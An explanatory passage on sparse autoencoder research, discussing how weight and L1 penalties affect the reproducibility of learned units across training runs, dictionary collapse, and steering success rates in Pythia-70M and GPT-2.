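If units correspond to real features of a language model, training from different random starts should produce many of the same units. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) increased this overlap by adding a small penalty on the squares of the autoencoder's weights, as reported in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared three random starts. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both closely matched those of a single unit in another run.

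The study counted a unit as live if its encoder weights and its direction were still roughly aligned. Among live units, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%, while the average interpretability score barely changed. With 40 units active per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 units were live under the penalty.

Nearly 90% of the dictionary collapsed, which is almost the opposite of balancing. If only the live units fired, their average frequency was 2.4%, compared with 0.24% when activity was spread across all units. The collapse also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 live units is about 600 reproducible units, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number probably rose, but by much less than the percentages suggest.

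Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they did not run that comparison. They also found that adding a unit's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. But they had first excluded 115 of the 300 units sampled from the penalised dictionary because these lacked a valid explanation. Counting trials of the excluded units as failures would reduce the rate to 8.0%.

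A penalty on activity can also make different runs produce more similar units. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the direction in which a model's activations vary most. One unit can represent this direction, but so can several partly aligned units whose other components cancel out. TopK favours neither solution, because it limits how many units fire but not how strongly. An L1 penalty favours the single unit, which needs less total activity. Adding this penalty on GPT-2 increased the similarity of units between runs, including outside that main direction.

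Neither penalty steers units towards a common frequency, so agreement between runs can improve without balancing. Agreement also does not prove that the units match the features. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so different runs can learn the same general unit with the same words missing.
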